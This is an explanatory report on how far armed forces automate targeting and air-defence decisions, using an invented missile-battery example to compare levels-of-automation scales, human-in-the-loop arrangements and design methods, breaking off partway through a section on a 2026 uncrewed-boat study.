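# How Much Military Decision-Making to Automate, and the Risks to Human Understanding, Prediction and Control

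## Military decisions and the machine's part in them

Armed forces use machines to perform parts of military decisions that people once made unaided. Radar software separates aircraft from clutter, databases rank possible targets, and some missiles choose which ship in a group to strike. Automation means using a machine to do something that a person used to do or could do, and it predates the current enthusiasm for artificial intelligence (AI). Wood, Robbins and colleagues note in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that decision-support software dates from the 1970s and that weapons that pick their own targets have existed for decades. Machines can now perform more of the steps in a decision, and much faster. Commanders and ministries therefore have to decide how much of each step to hand over. People remain answerable for the result, but they may no longer be able to understand, predict or stop what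 the machine does.

### From detection to assessment

Targeting is the process of selecting targets, ranking them and matching a response to each. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the pursuit of a target that turns up during operations into six steps, informally called the kill chain.

1. Find. Sensors detect something that might be a target. Commanders must already have told the people who run the sensors what to look for and where.
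2. Identify (the doctrine's word is "fix"). Staff establish what the object is, and where it is, precisely enough for a weapon to reach it.
3. Track. Sensors hold the object in view. If they lose it, the staff go back to identification and sometimes to the search.
4. Choose a response ("target"). Staff decide what effect they want and which weapon would produce it. They check the law of war, the no-strike list, the likely harm to civilians and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that state when a force may fire. Then they obtain approval. This can be the longest step, because it has the most requirements.
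5. Engage. The force acts, usually by firing, though jamming a radar or attacking a computer network also counts.
6. Assess. Analysts work out what happened and whether to try again.

The steps overlap in practice. An armed drone can find and identify a target almost at once, and a hurried staff will run several checks in parallel. The time available depends on the kind of operation. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) contrasts deliberate targeting, where planners locate the target days or weeks ahead, with dynamic targeting, where the target emerges during operations or within 24 hours of the strike.

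Much of the decision to use force is made before a weapon is released. *The Human Element in Decisions about the Use of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a guide for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, separates three levels of command. Strategic command turns a political aim into military objectives, operational command turns those objectives into tasks for particular forces, and tactical command directs the units and weapons that engage the enemy. The guide depicts the process as an iceberg, with the weapon's release at the visible tip and the decisions that shaped it under water. The levels also overlap. Tollast and colleagues expect tactical decisions to have greater strategic consequences as small units acquire drones and rockets that can reach headquarters far behind the front.

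### An air-defence battery

In an example invented to illustrate later distinctions, an air-defence battery with a radar and several missile launchers protects an airbase. Ballistic missiles fall steeply and very fast, so the crew can usually tell them from aircraft. Cruise missiles are harder to identify because friendly jets return to the airbase low, at much the same speed and often from the same direction. The radar first detects a low-flying cruise missile at 30 kilometres. The crew must launch an interceptor before the missile comes within five kilometres, and at 250 metres a second that leaves them 100 seconds from detection to launch.

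Each jet carries a transponder that identifies it as a friend by answering a coded radio query. Transponders can fail or suffer combat damage, so the battery's software also uses each track's speed, height and course to label it friend, missile or unknown. A commander and two operators watch the screen. They could shoot down their own pilot, or hold fire while a missile hits the base. If eight missiles and two jets arrive together, the crew has 100 seconds to judge ten tracks.

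The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification, all of which matter here: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, what type of platform it is, and what it intends. A silent transponder does not establish any of these, but a turn towards the runway is good evidence of intent. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli leave such self-defence out of their scheme, but earlier decisions still shape it. Someone at the operational level set the corridor that returning jets use. If that person moved it this morning without telling the battery, much of the mistake has been made before the radar detects anything.

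### Advice and autonomous action

Autonomy is narrower than automation and concerns how far a machine can operate without a person once someone has started it. Some writers reserve the word for machines that adapt to circumstances their programmers did not specify, and call those with fixed programs merely automated. The most commonly cited official definition of an autonomous weapon system does not make this distinction. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) reports that the US Department of Defense's test is whether a system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Israeli Harpy, an older missile that homes in on enemy radars, meets that test, but a language model that drafts an entire campaign plan does not, however sophisticated, because a person still has to act on the plan.

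The language model belongs with decision support systems, software that informs or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. That person has a chance to catch the machine's error before a shot is fired, but advisory systems are not necessarily safer. HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, warns that they may erode a commander's ability to judge proportionality, which means whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Wood and colleagues think offloading judgment to the machine is a greater worry with advisory software than with autonomous weapons, where they see the main dangers as unreliability, unpredictability and mistaken attacks.

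Their survey covers much more than these two families. They wrote it to persuade people to stop arguing about "military AI" as though it were one thing. The table lists some of the systems they describe.

| Kind of system | Example | What the machine does | A likely source of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence processing | Primer's audio software | Filters intercepted speech, translates and summarises it | Harmless local idioms that look suspicious |
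| Target recommendation | Lavender (Israel) | Scores and ranks people by phone, messaging and residence data | People who accept the ranking too readily |
| "Last mile" autonomy | TAF Drones' module (Ukraine) | Guides a drone to its target after the radio link fails | A mistaken target with nobody able to correct it |
| Full mission autonomy | Helsing's Centaur (Germany) | Flew a Gripen E fighter in a test against a piloted one | Pressure to treat the human commander as a bottleneck |
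| Swarms | Mostly in development | Coordinates many drones at once | Group behaviour that people cannot interpret |
| Maintenance | PANDA (US Air Force) | Predicts which parts will fail | Destroyed aircraft that leave no data to learn from |
| Paperwork | GAMECHANGER (US) | Searches defence policy documents | Little, because it mainly retrieves text; a language model that reworded the rules could alter their legal meaning |

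Public knowledge of these systems is uneven. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, and the main source on several others is the manufacturer's marketing. This does not undermine the central point that evidence of a face-recognition program misidentifying people is no reason to distrust a maintenance schedule. Wood and colleagues allow that different kinds of system share some problems. One that matters a great deal in war is that a system trained on past data may cope badly when the enemy does something new, whether the system orders spare parts or recognises tanks.

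### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand describes a person's role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve each action. When a human is on the loop, the machine acts by itself and the person can only supervise and stop it. When humans are out of the loop, nobody is involved once the system is active.

The commander of an air defense battery is in the loop if the battery launches an interceptor only when the commander presses the launch button, and on the loop if the software fires at whatever it labels a missile unless the commander cancels. The two arrangements differ most when the commander does nothing, whether from doubt or because ten tracks are too many to handle. A battery that requires approval then lets the missile through, while one that fires unless vetoed may shoot at a returning friendly jet.

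People use the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* requires commanders to remain the final arbiters of lethal force and calls this a human on the loop, although a supervisor with a veto decides only the cases that he or she catches in time. Even an operator in the loop may exercise hardly any judgment, as in an example from *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) in which the operator approves each recommended strike by reflex. US policy accordingly uses the term "human judgment" and avoids "human control". *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) explains that a formal role does not establish whether a person can understand what the system is doing, monitor it as it happens, intervene when it goes wrong and answer for the outcome.

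### What the person knows and can do

To judge any of this, the crew needs to understand what is happening outside the cabin. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, gave the standard account of situation awareness, which has three levels. At the lowest level, perception, the battery commander notices a track that gives no transponder reply. At the second, comprehension, the commander sees that the track follows the return corridor and is probably a damaged jet. At the highest, projection, the commander expects the jet to slow down and turn for the runway within the next twenty seconds. A commander who sees all ten symbols on the screen but has no idea what they mean has reached only the lowest level.

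Situation awareness is mainly about the world. A person who works with an automated system must also have some grasp of the machine, and that grasp has three separate parts.

Understanding is a person's grasp of what the machine is doing, why, and where it is likely to be wrong. Predictability is how well people can foresee the machine's behaviour in given conditions. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, combines the two in calling for AI that does what people expect, for intelligible reasons. Control is the practical ability to direct, limit, correct or stop the machine in time to change the outcome. Timing matters most in this definition, since a stop button that works only after the missile has hit gives no control.

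It is tempting to suppose that the three arrive together. They need not, as a case of each on its own will show.

Operators can understand what a machine is doing without having predicted it or being able to control it. Suppose jamming cuts the command link to an attack drone and the drone's last-mile software takes over, but the video still reaches the crew. They watch the software lock on to a farm vehicle with a long boom, and they can tell that it has mistaken the boom for a gun barrel. No such vehicle appeared in the trials, so they did not foresee the mistake, and with the link down they cannot correct it.

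A weapon can be predictable even if it is unreliable, poorly understood and beyond control after launch. Suppose a missile steers itself by image recognition, takes no orders once fired, and has lost its target over snow at dusk in trial after trial. Nobody has found out why, but the crew knows it will lose its target if they fire it in those conditions. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes predictability from reliability because failure can itself be predictable. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), also uses "predictability" in a broader sense, to mean knowing what outcome will result. This is harder to achieve because the surroundings trigger an autonomous system's actions, and the user seldom knows the surroundings completely.

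*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a case in which people have control without understanding or prediction. Opaque identification software wrongly flags a person as a threat, an error its users could not have foreseen. A human overseer reviews the video, sees that the person carries no weapon, and can reject the assessment. In an autonomous weapon, the same error could lead to an attack. The overseer's check is the only protection, and it depends on having the footage and the time to review it.

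### Why forces automate, and how far

The most obvious reason to automate is time. The battery has 100 seconds, and a crew that deliberates will respond too late to some of its tracks. Another reason is the number of objects to sort. Tollast and colleagues write that a British force facing a Russian combined arms army, a formation of several divisions, might have to sort thousands of objects moving across thousands of square kilometres. In one such army, these would include 170 drone crews. They also cite reports that the United States and Israel carried out nearly 900 strikes on Iran in the first 12 hours of their campaign in February 2026. That averages about one every 48 seconds, but the strikes drew on decades of accumulated data, so the figure does not mean that anyone decided in 48 seconds.

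Lost communications are another reason to automate. Ukrainian firms sell last-mile modules that let a drone continue its attack when Russian jamming breaks the link to its pilot. Forces also want to manage with fewer people. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, published by the JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, projects that full digitisation could raise the alliance's targeting capacity more than tenfold with no additional staff. This is an advocate's projection, and Tollast and colleagues give reasons for caution about it. An enemy will broadcast false signals to draw fire, munitions run short, and a force that strikes quickly without coordination may wear an opponent down without defeating it. They conclude that people will still have to make many targeting decisions, in several stages.

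A force can choose the degree of automation separately for each step. The battery's software can do all of the finding and tracking, which no person could do by hand fast enough. It can suggest what a detected object is and leave the launch to the commander, or it can launch unaided against ballistic missiles and wait for approval against anything slower. Engineers have devised scales that rank such arrangements by degree of automation, and the best known has ten levels.

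Small decisions to automate separate steps can add up to a large one. Tollast and colleagues describe a satellite that detects a target and a drone that inspects it and instantly sends the coordinates to an artillery unit, so that the whole process takes seconds and involves no human. The satellite and the drone each supply only information when considered separately.

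## Scales that describe how much a machine decides

Engineers used to assign each task entirely to a person or a machine, depending on their relative strengths. *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a textbook by Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists such strengths. People are better at judgment and inductive reasoning, while machines respond faster and apply great force more smoothly. This method would assign the battery's radar to the machine and the launch to the commander. It doesn't cover a launch that software prepares and the commander approves with one press of a button.

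### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and his colleague William Verplank devised a ten-level scale to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate a submersible's arms and sensors from a distance. It paid particular attention to supervisory control, in which a person gives instructions and watches while a computer handles the details. The table paraphrases the scale in the form Sheridan used in a 1992 book.

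| Level | What the machine does | The person's say before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The person decides and acts |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | The person decides and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | The person decides and acts |
| 5 | Recommends one option and carries it out if the person agrees | Approval |
| 6 | Announces an action and carries it out when a time limit expires | Veto (approval ends here) |
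| 7 | Acts, then always reports | None (the veto ends here) |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | None |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its program calls for a report | None |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | None |

Level 5 puts a human in the loop, and level 6 puts a human on the loop. At level 7, the human can no longer stop a launch. The machine's freedom to act barely changes from level 7 to level 9, but the human learns less at each level about what it has done. This matters when a machine acts repeatedly. At level 7, a commander who hears at once that the software has fired at a returning jet can switch it off before it fires at another, whereas at level 8 the commander would have to ask to find out.

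The list mixes two separate matters. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski pointed out in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, a 2003 NASA paper, that levels 2 to 4 concern who makes the decision, while levels 5 to 9 concern how it is carried out. The list also leaves out everything that comes before a choice. A crew at level 2 picks freely from a full set of options but may rely entirely on software to identify a track as a missile.

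### A level for each function

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that can be automated into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system is described by four levels. The functions match the kill chain fairly closely. Finding and tracking a target is acquiring information, identifying it is analysis, choosing a response is selecting an action, and engaging the target is carrying the action out.

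Suppose the battery's maker offers two versions of the crew's screen, a labelled display and a raw display.

| Function | Labelled display | Raw display |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar follows every track and lists the nearest first | The same |
| Analysing it | Software labels each track friend, missile or unknown, and the crew sees the label | Software shows speed, height, course and any transponder reply, and the crew decides what the track is |
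| Selecting an action | Software proposes an interceptor for each track it has labelled a missile | Software proposes an interceptor for each track the crew has called a missile |
| Carrying it out | Software launches once the commander approves | The same |

Both versions are at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the machine proposes a launch and waits for approval, but they fail in different ways. Suppose a damaged jet returns to base low and fast with a failed transponder. The labelled display shows it as a missile with an interceptor already assigned, and nothing on the screen gives the commander a reason to hesitate. An operator with the raw display could notice the track slowing and turning toward the runway.

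The raw display is also dangerous, because a missile may get through before anyone examines its track. When eight missiles and two jets arrive together, one person examining the tracks in turn has ten seconds for each. If all three crew members share the work, they have about 30 seconds for each. Compared with the labelled display, the raw display puts more of the risk on the base and less on the pilots. A buyer who saw only the number 5 would not know there was a choice between these risks.

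Researchers sometimes turn the profile back into a single ordering, the degree of automation, which counts both a higher level and a later stage as more automation. The labelled display has a higher degree than the raw one because it automates more of the analysis and is otherwise the same. Comparisons are less clear when each system is more automated at a different stage. One battery might label the tracks but leave the crew to launch by hand, while another leaves identification to the crew and automatically launches at whatever they call a missile. Giving more weight to the later stage ranks the second battery higher. Whether it is also more dangerous depends on whether mistaken labels or slow launches are the greater threat.

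### Scales for operators, spacecraft and weapons law

Mica Endsley, whose account of situation awareness appeared earlier, wanted to keep operators involved in a task, because people who have dropped out of it perform worse when the automation fails. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) splits a task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Its ten levels, from manual control to full automation, assign each part to the person, the machine or both. In "batch processing", one of the intermediate levels, a person chooses an option and the machine carries it out.

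Moving up a level sometimes gives the person back part of the decision. At level 6, "blended decision making", the machine selects an option and carries it out if the person consents, but the person may substitute another. At level 7, the "rigid system", the person selects the option, but only from a short list that the machine has drawn up. A battery crew could reasonably prefer level 7 when the list is good and level 6 when it is not.

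Proud and his colleagues at NASA were designing flight-management software for a planned spaceplane, whose missions included launching and docking as a rescue vehicle with nobody on board. They took their four functions from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) of the American military strategist John Boyd. They liked Boyd's version because it includes feedback. A decision can lead to more observation instead of action, as when a battery commander holds fire and watches a doubtful track for five more seconds.

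NASA's scale has eight levels, each described separately for every function. People do most of the work at levels 1 and 2 and share it with the computer at levels 3 to 5. From level 6 upwards the computer works independently, and people see less and can override less. For the "act" function, the computer needs a person's approval at level 3. At level 4 the person has a fixed time to veto the action, and at level 5 that time varies with the circumstances. At level 6 the person can override only after the computer has acted. A late override may be very useful in orbit, where a crew may still be able to correct a manoeuvre, but it cannot undo an interceptor's hit on a jet.

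On this scale the labelled display scores roughly 6 for observe, 6 for orient, 7 for decide and 3 for act. The raw display scores the same except for orient, where it scores 4, so this scale distinguishes the two. Proud and colleagues warn against comparing scores across columns, because a 5 for act differs in costs and training needs from a 5 for orient. They wrote the scale to go with a questionnaire for choosing levels. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for uncrewed naval boats.

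Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, devised a five-level scale for a legal purpose. *Losing control of our humanity* (Sharkey and Brehm, 2014) set out an early version while arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) revised it for the governments that discuss such weapons under a United Nations convention. At level 1, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At level 2, a program lists targets and a person chooses among them. From level 3 up, the program picks the target. A person must approve it at level 3, has a limited time to veto it at level 4, and takes no part at level 5.

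Sharkey considers level 1 ideal, provided that the person knows the current situation in the target area, can deliberate and can call off the attack. Level 2 could be acceptable if the person actually deliberates, though Sharkey worries that people tend to choose the top option in a ranked list. Sharkey rejects the other three levels, including level 3, even though it requires a person to approve every attack. The objection to level 3 relies on experiments in which operators accepted a computer's proposal and stopped looking for evidence against it.

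This scale depends on who picks the target, so the two displays fall at different levels. The labelled display is at level 3. With the raw display the crew picks the target, which is closer to level 1, although ten seconds per track is too short for what Sharkey means by deliberation. A battery that fires at ballistic missiles unless the commander vetoes the launch is at level 4, so it also fails.

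That last verdict is hard to accept as it stands. Sharkey and Brehm observe that existing missile defences react within seconds and leave their operators little to do except switch them on and off. They add that armed forces had so far used these systems in fairly uncluttered places without civilians. The five levels don't account for the type of target or the place. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) address this gap with "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, where the weapon will operate and how it performs its tasks, and the "then" part states the level of human control that the law would require for that use.

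So many scales are in use that a level number means little unless the scale is named. Depending on the scale, "Level 4" can describe a machine that offers advice or one that fires unless somebody objects.

| Scale | Number of levels | Made for | What "level 4" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 10 | Describing the control of undersea vehicles | The machine recommends one option |
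| Parasuraman and colleagues | A continuum for each of four functions | Deciding which functions to automate, and how far | Nothing fixed |
| Endsley and Kaber | 10 | Keeping operators involved | Person and machine both propose options, the person selects one, and both carry it out |
| Proud and colleagues | 8 for each of four functions | Designing spacecraft software | For "act", the machine proceeds unless vetoed within a fixed time |
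| Sharkey | 5 | Judging whether human control of a weapon is lawful | The attack proceeds unless vetoed within a limited time |

### Whether the machine's gain is the person's loss

A scale that runs from human control to automation implies that more of one means less of the other. The levels used for self-driving cars make this assumption. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks it has misled designers for decades. His *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) replaces the single scale with two axes, one for automation and one for human control. A surgical robot is high on both, because the surgeon can make finer incisions with it than by hand. A bicycle gives its rider a lot of control with little automation, and a land mine is low on both.

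Defensive weapons appear on this chart beside airbags and pacemakers, with high automation and low human control, because there is no time for anyone to intervene. While the battery is firing, Shneiderman therefore places it about where the old line would have. The chart is more useful for the hours before firing. If the commander can draw the return corridor on a map, and the software then blocks automatic launches at anything inside it, the battery gains an automatic function that also gives the commander a new way to protect the pilots.

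Part of this dispute is about the word "control". Sheridan and Verplank's levels grade authority over a single action, where giving more authority to the machine leaves less for the human. If the software may launch without permission, the commander cannot stop a launch by withholding permission. Shneiderman uses the word to mean something closer to the ability to get the result one wants, which a surgeon can gain while letting a machine steady the instrument. Both usages are legitimate, but losing authority over one step does not necessarily mean losing control over the outcome, and an excellent map display does not guarantee a commander authority over the launch.

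### Levels as a ladder, and the work people and machines share

In the United States, the levels became a plan for development, with each level treated as a stage to reach. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the secretary of defense independent advice, objected to this in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The task force had seen the armed services spend a lot of time and money defining autonomy, and it told the Pentagon to abandon levels altogether.

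One of its reasons was that a system can be at several levels at once. No single level would describe the whole mission if the battery fired at ballistic missiles unless vetoed (level 6) but waited for approval to fire at low, slow tracks (level 5), while its radar tracked everything without human help.

The task force also thought that a scale of machine functions draws attention away from the people who have to work with the machine. In its view, designers then leave gaps that the services fill with extra staff, and the resulting system copes badly with the unexpected. This is plausible, but the report's most striking staffing figure is weak support for it, because the extra staff may have had nothing to do with a flawed scale. The task force found that a single drone patrol often needed 170 people, and traced this to demand that had outgrown the design. Planners had expected 20 patrol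 orbits, but commanders came to want 85 around the clock.

The Defense Science Board proposed that designers examine a system in three ways instead of using levels. They should ask what automation does for people of different rank, from the operator of one vehicle to the mission commander. They should track how the division of work between people and computers may change between take-off and landing. They should also look for trade-offs in the wider system, such as software that is precise in expected conditions but brittle in others. This proposal differs less from the earlier approach than the board's language suggests, because designers would still allocate each function to a person or a computer, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had them do, but separately for each rank and each phase of the mission.

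Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich go further in *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (2017). They think designers should not start by allocating functions, because much of the work belongs to neither person nor machine alone. Suppose a battery operator suspects that a track is a damaged jet. The operator radios the pilot while the software projects the track towards the runway, and each result affects how useful the other is. A profile might record that person and machine "share" the analysis, but it would not show that the operator needs the projection before the call ends. Johnson and his colleagues want designers to ask who can perform each task and who can help, and then work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other.

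The critics disagree about what should replace these scales. Shneiderman rejects the idea, found in earlier work by Johnson, that computers can be teammates or partners. He wants designers to treat computers as powerful tools that people operate.

### Describing a system and designing one

In his textbook, Sheridan mentions the complaint that the levels give designers no guidance, and replies that he and Verplank never intended their 1978 work to give any. Shneiderman quotes a remark from 2000 in which Sheridan expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels. The Defense Science Board partly accepts this defence. It describes the original scale as a vocabulary for the state of interaction at a given moment, and blames later readers for turning it into a roadmap.

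This is a good defence of the 1978 scale, but it does not apply to most of the later ones. Parasuraman and colleagues, including Sheridan, presented their 2000 model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, so readers can reasonably expect design advice from it. NASA's engineers wrote theirs for people designing a vehicle, and Sharkey wrote his to judge which weapons should be allowed.

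Christopher Wickens, another of the three, defends the model as a design aid. David Kaber, Endsley's co-author on the 1999 scale, had come to question how much such models help designers. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of the idea can meet some of Kaber's concerns.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who also responded to Kaber, raise a difficulty for the purely descriptive defence too. They agree with Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so their predictions may not match what happens in practice. Levels describe authority reliably, because checking the battery's settings or running a drill will show whether it launches when the commander does nothing. But they don't describe how the commander reaches a decision, since one who studies the track data before approving a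 launch and one who approves by reflex are both at level 5.

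## Choosing a level for a given task

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens included a procedure for choosing levels of automation in their model of four functions. A designer proposes a level for one function, predicts how people will work at that level, and revises the proposal if they are likely to work poorly. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so the designer cannot judge a proposal by the machine's performance alone.

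### Testing a proposal

Suppose the battery's designer proposes the labelled display, in which software decides whether each track is a friend or a missile. The designer first considers how the display would affect the crew's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. Workload would fall, which is the purpose of the proposal. Situation awareness would probably suffer, because a crew that sees only a label may not notice a track slowing down. Six months of correct labels would encourage complacency, which means checking a machine too little because it is usually right. Skill would also decay, so an operator who last identified a track by hand in training would do it slowly when the software fails.

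The designer might therefore keep the labels, show speed, height and course beside them, and have the crew identify tracks by hand on quiet days. The designer then puts this version through the same tests. If the crew can handle the extra work, the designer considers how reliable the software is, how serious its mistakes would be and how easily it connects to other systems. If the labels fail mainly on jets with damaged transponders, a mistake could get a pilot killed. That is a reason to use the labels only to choose which track the crew examines next, and not to assign an interceptor. The designer also needs to check the connections because the software relies on a stored return corridor, which headquarters may have moved that morning.

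The designer then repeats the exercise for the launch, and may have to reconsider the earlier choice. In *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024) warn that a high level of automation for carrying out an action can create a supervision task that did not exist at lower levels. These engineers at Airbus's defence division define six levels for each of the four functions and provide a decision tree whose questions lead the designer to one of them. They were still validating the framework when they published it.

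Parasuraman and colleagues' procedure lets a designer accept a loss on one criterion for a gain on another, but it doesn't specify how to weigh them, so two careful designers can choose different levels. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of design rules from the US civil aviation regulator, is stricter. It permits automation only where the system performs better and people remain as involved, as aware of the situation and as capable as before. Read literally, this would rule out a battery that fires unless the commander vetoes it, because the commander is less involved in each launch.

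Both tests depend on predictions about people, which Jamieson and Skraaning see as the weak point of such models. They want researchers to move from constrained laboratory tasks to the problems that designers of real control rooms face. For the battery, this would mean testing real crews in a realistic simulator before choosing the level of automation.

### Adding up the expected losses

A force can put numbers on part of the choice. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures, and noted that it can also compare one mode of automation with another. In the battery's case, a miss is a hostile track that nobody fires on in time, and a false alarm is a shot at a friendly one. The rule weighs each error by its likelihood and its cost:

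Expected loss = (hostile tracks × chance of missing one × cost of a miss) + (friendly tracks × chance of firing on one × cost of that error)

This example compares two settings, using invented error rates. When the commander must approve each launch, the battery misses 20% of hostile tracks because some approvals come too late, and it wrongly fires on 1% of friendly tracks. When the software fires unless the commander vetoes the launch, the battery misses 5% of hostile tracks and wrongly fires on 4% of friendly ones. Each error counts as one unit of harm.

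| Tracks | Loss if the commander must approve | Loss if the software fires unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| 95 hostile, 5 friendly | 19.00 + 0.05 = 19.05 | 4.75 + 0.20 = 4.95 |
| 5 hostile, 95 friendly | 1.00 + 0.95 = 1.95 | 0.25 + 3.80 = 4.05 |

With the same crew and software, the battery should fire unless vetoed during the raid but wait for approval on the quiet night. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the two settings do equally well when one track in six is hostile.

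Few commanders would consider a missed missile and a wrongful shot equally bad. In the raid, approval becomes the better setting only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than 95 times as bad as missing a missile. For the earlier case of eight missiles and two jets, the threshold is 20 times. On the quiet night, the veto setting is better if a miss is more than 3.8 times as bad as a wrongful shot. A commander whose base keeps its fuel beside the barracks could well judge a miss to be that much worse.

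The error rates are the weakest part of the calculation. On the quiet night, with both kinds of error weighted equally, the veto setting would be the better choice if it wrongly fired on 1.7% of friendly tracks instead of 4%. A trial with 100 friendly passes would produce about two wrongful shots at the lower rate and four at the higher, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. The rates also change with the load, since a commander who approves launches in time when tracks arrive one at a time will be late more often when ten arrive together. They will change again in war, because the enemy decides how the missiles fly.

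The expected-value calculation leaves out law and responsibility. If one of the tracks may be an airliner, the law requires precautions however favourable the total is. Two settings with equal losses may also differ in whether the commander who answers for a dead pilot approved the shot or failed to cancel it in the four seconds available. Averages also hide clustered losses, since a software fault that affects one type of jet could bring down four of them in an evening after months without an error. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value, and a force that could absorb scattered losses but not the loss of a squadron would want one that takes the worst case into account.

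### Matching the machine to the reasoning

The rule depends on someone having measured how well people and machines do the task. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014), Mary Cummings, an engineer then at Duke University, gives designers a guide for the earlier stage when they have only a description of the work. Jens Rasmussen had sorted behaviour by the reasoning it requires into skill, rules and knowledge, and Cummings added expertise. The examples from the battery are this report's additions.

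| Kind of reasoning | What it involves | In an aircraft | In the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Correcting a gap between the actual and the intended state, almost without thought | Holding height and heading | Keeping the radar on a track |
| Rule | Recognising a situation and following a stored procedure | Consulting the manual when an engine light comes on | Checking a track against the return corridor |
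| Knowledge | Reasoning from a mental model when no procedure clearly fits | Deciding in 2009 to ditch an airliner in the Hudson River | Working out that a silent track is a damaged jet |
| Expertise | Quick judgment, formed by handling many uncertain situations | A pilot who has coped with many system failures | Suspecting that the enemy has begun to fly missiles down the corridor |

Skill-based tasks are the easiest to automate. An autopilot does not tire, whereas people struggle to pay close attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes, and their muscles respond about half a second late. Computers also follow a procedure more consistently than people, provided they have selected the right one. The case for using people grows stronger as tasks require more expertise.

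Cummings's other axis is uncertainty, which can outweigh the kind of reasoning a task requires. Steering is a skill, but a computer steers badly if its sensors are poor. Route planning mostly follows rules, but an optimising program accounts only for the variables its designers thought of, which may not include the enemy's actions. Cummings thinks rule-based tasks are well suited to people and software working together.

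Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, applied the scheme to weapons and concluded that a drone could plausibly attack a fixed target on a military base, as many missiles already did, but could not yet recognise a particular person in live video and establish that the weapon would kill nobody else. That judgment rested partly on a program that named objects correctly 15.8% of the time across some 22,000 categories. Image recognition has advanced far beyond that, and current AI can work through problems for which nobody wrote a rule, so the 2017 boundary between tasks for people and tasks for computers is out of date. The uncertainty axis holds up better, because stronger reasoning does not reveal a bystander behind a wall if no sensor can see past it.

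### Designing for dependence

The ditching in the Hudson fits poorly with any scheme that assigns a task to either the human or the machine alone. The captain chose the river, but Cummings notes that after both engines fail, the Airbus's flight-control software trims the aircraft and sets its glide, which pilots find difficult to do by hand. Coactive design, Matthew Johnson and his colleagues' method from the previous section, starts with this kind of dependence between human and machine.

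The designer breaks the task into small parts and lists what each part requires. For each part, the designer asks whether the person and the machine could each do it alone, alone but unreliably, only with help, or not at all. The designer also records what help each could give the other, including optional help that makes the result faster or more reliable as well as help that is essential. Designers who only divide tasks between person and machine tend to miss the optional help.

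The designer derives three requirements for an operator who radios what may be a damaged jet while the software projects its track. The operator must be able to observe where the track will be when the call ends. The software must behave predictably, for instance by holding its proposed launch until a stated time, so that the operator knows how long the call can last. The operator must also be able to direct the software, so that marking the track as a friend immediately cancels the proposed launch.

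Two batteries at the same level of automation could differ on all three of these requirements. The method takes more work than picking a level, because the designer has to examine each part of the task from both sides. It also cannot add time, so if the missile is 15 seconds from the launch limit, the radio call is no longer an option. The two approaches are still compatible, and Ruscio and colleagues wrote their levels with coactive design in mind.

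### Three ways to delegate to uncrewed boats

In a 2026 study, Van Tuijn and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tried out different levels of automation with people who knew the work. In their scenario, an operator supervises several uncrewed boats on a surveillance mission. They built two interfaces. With the first, for task delegation (level 4 on their version of NASA's scale), the software proposes tasks for the boats and the operator selects among them. With the second, for goal delegation (level 6), the operator sets goals, and the software devises the tasks and starts the best one. The operator can intervene only after that task has begun.

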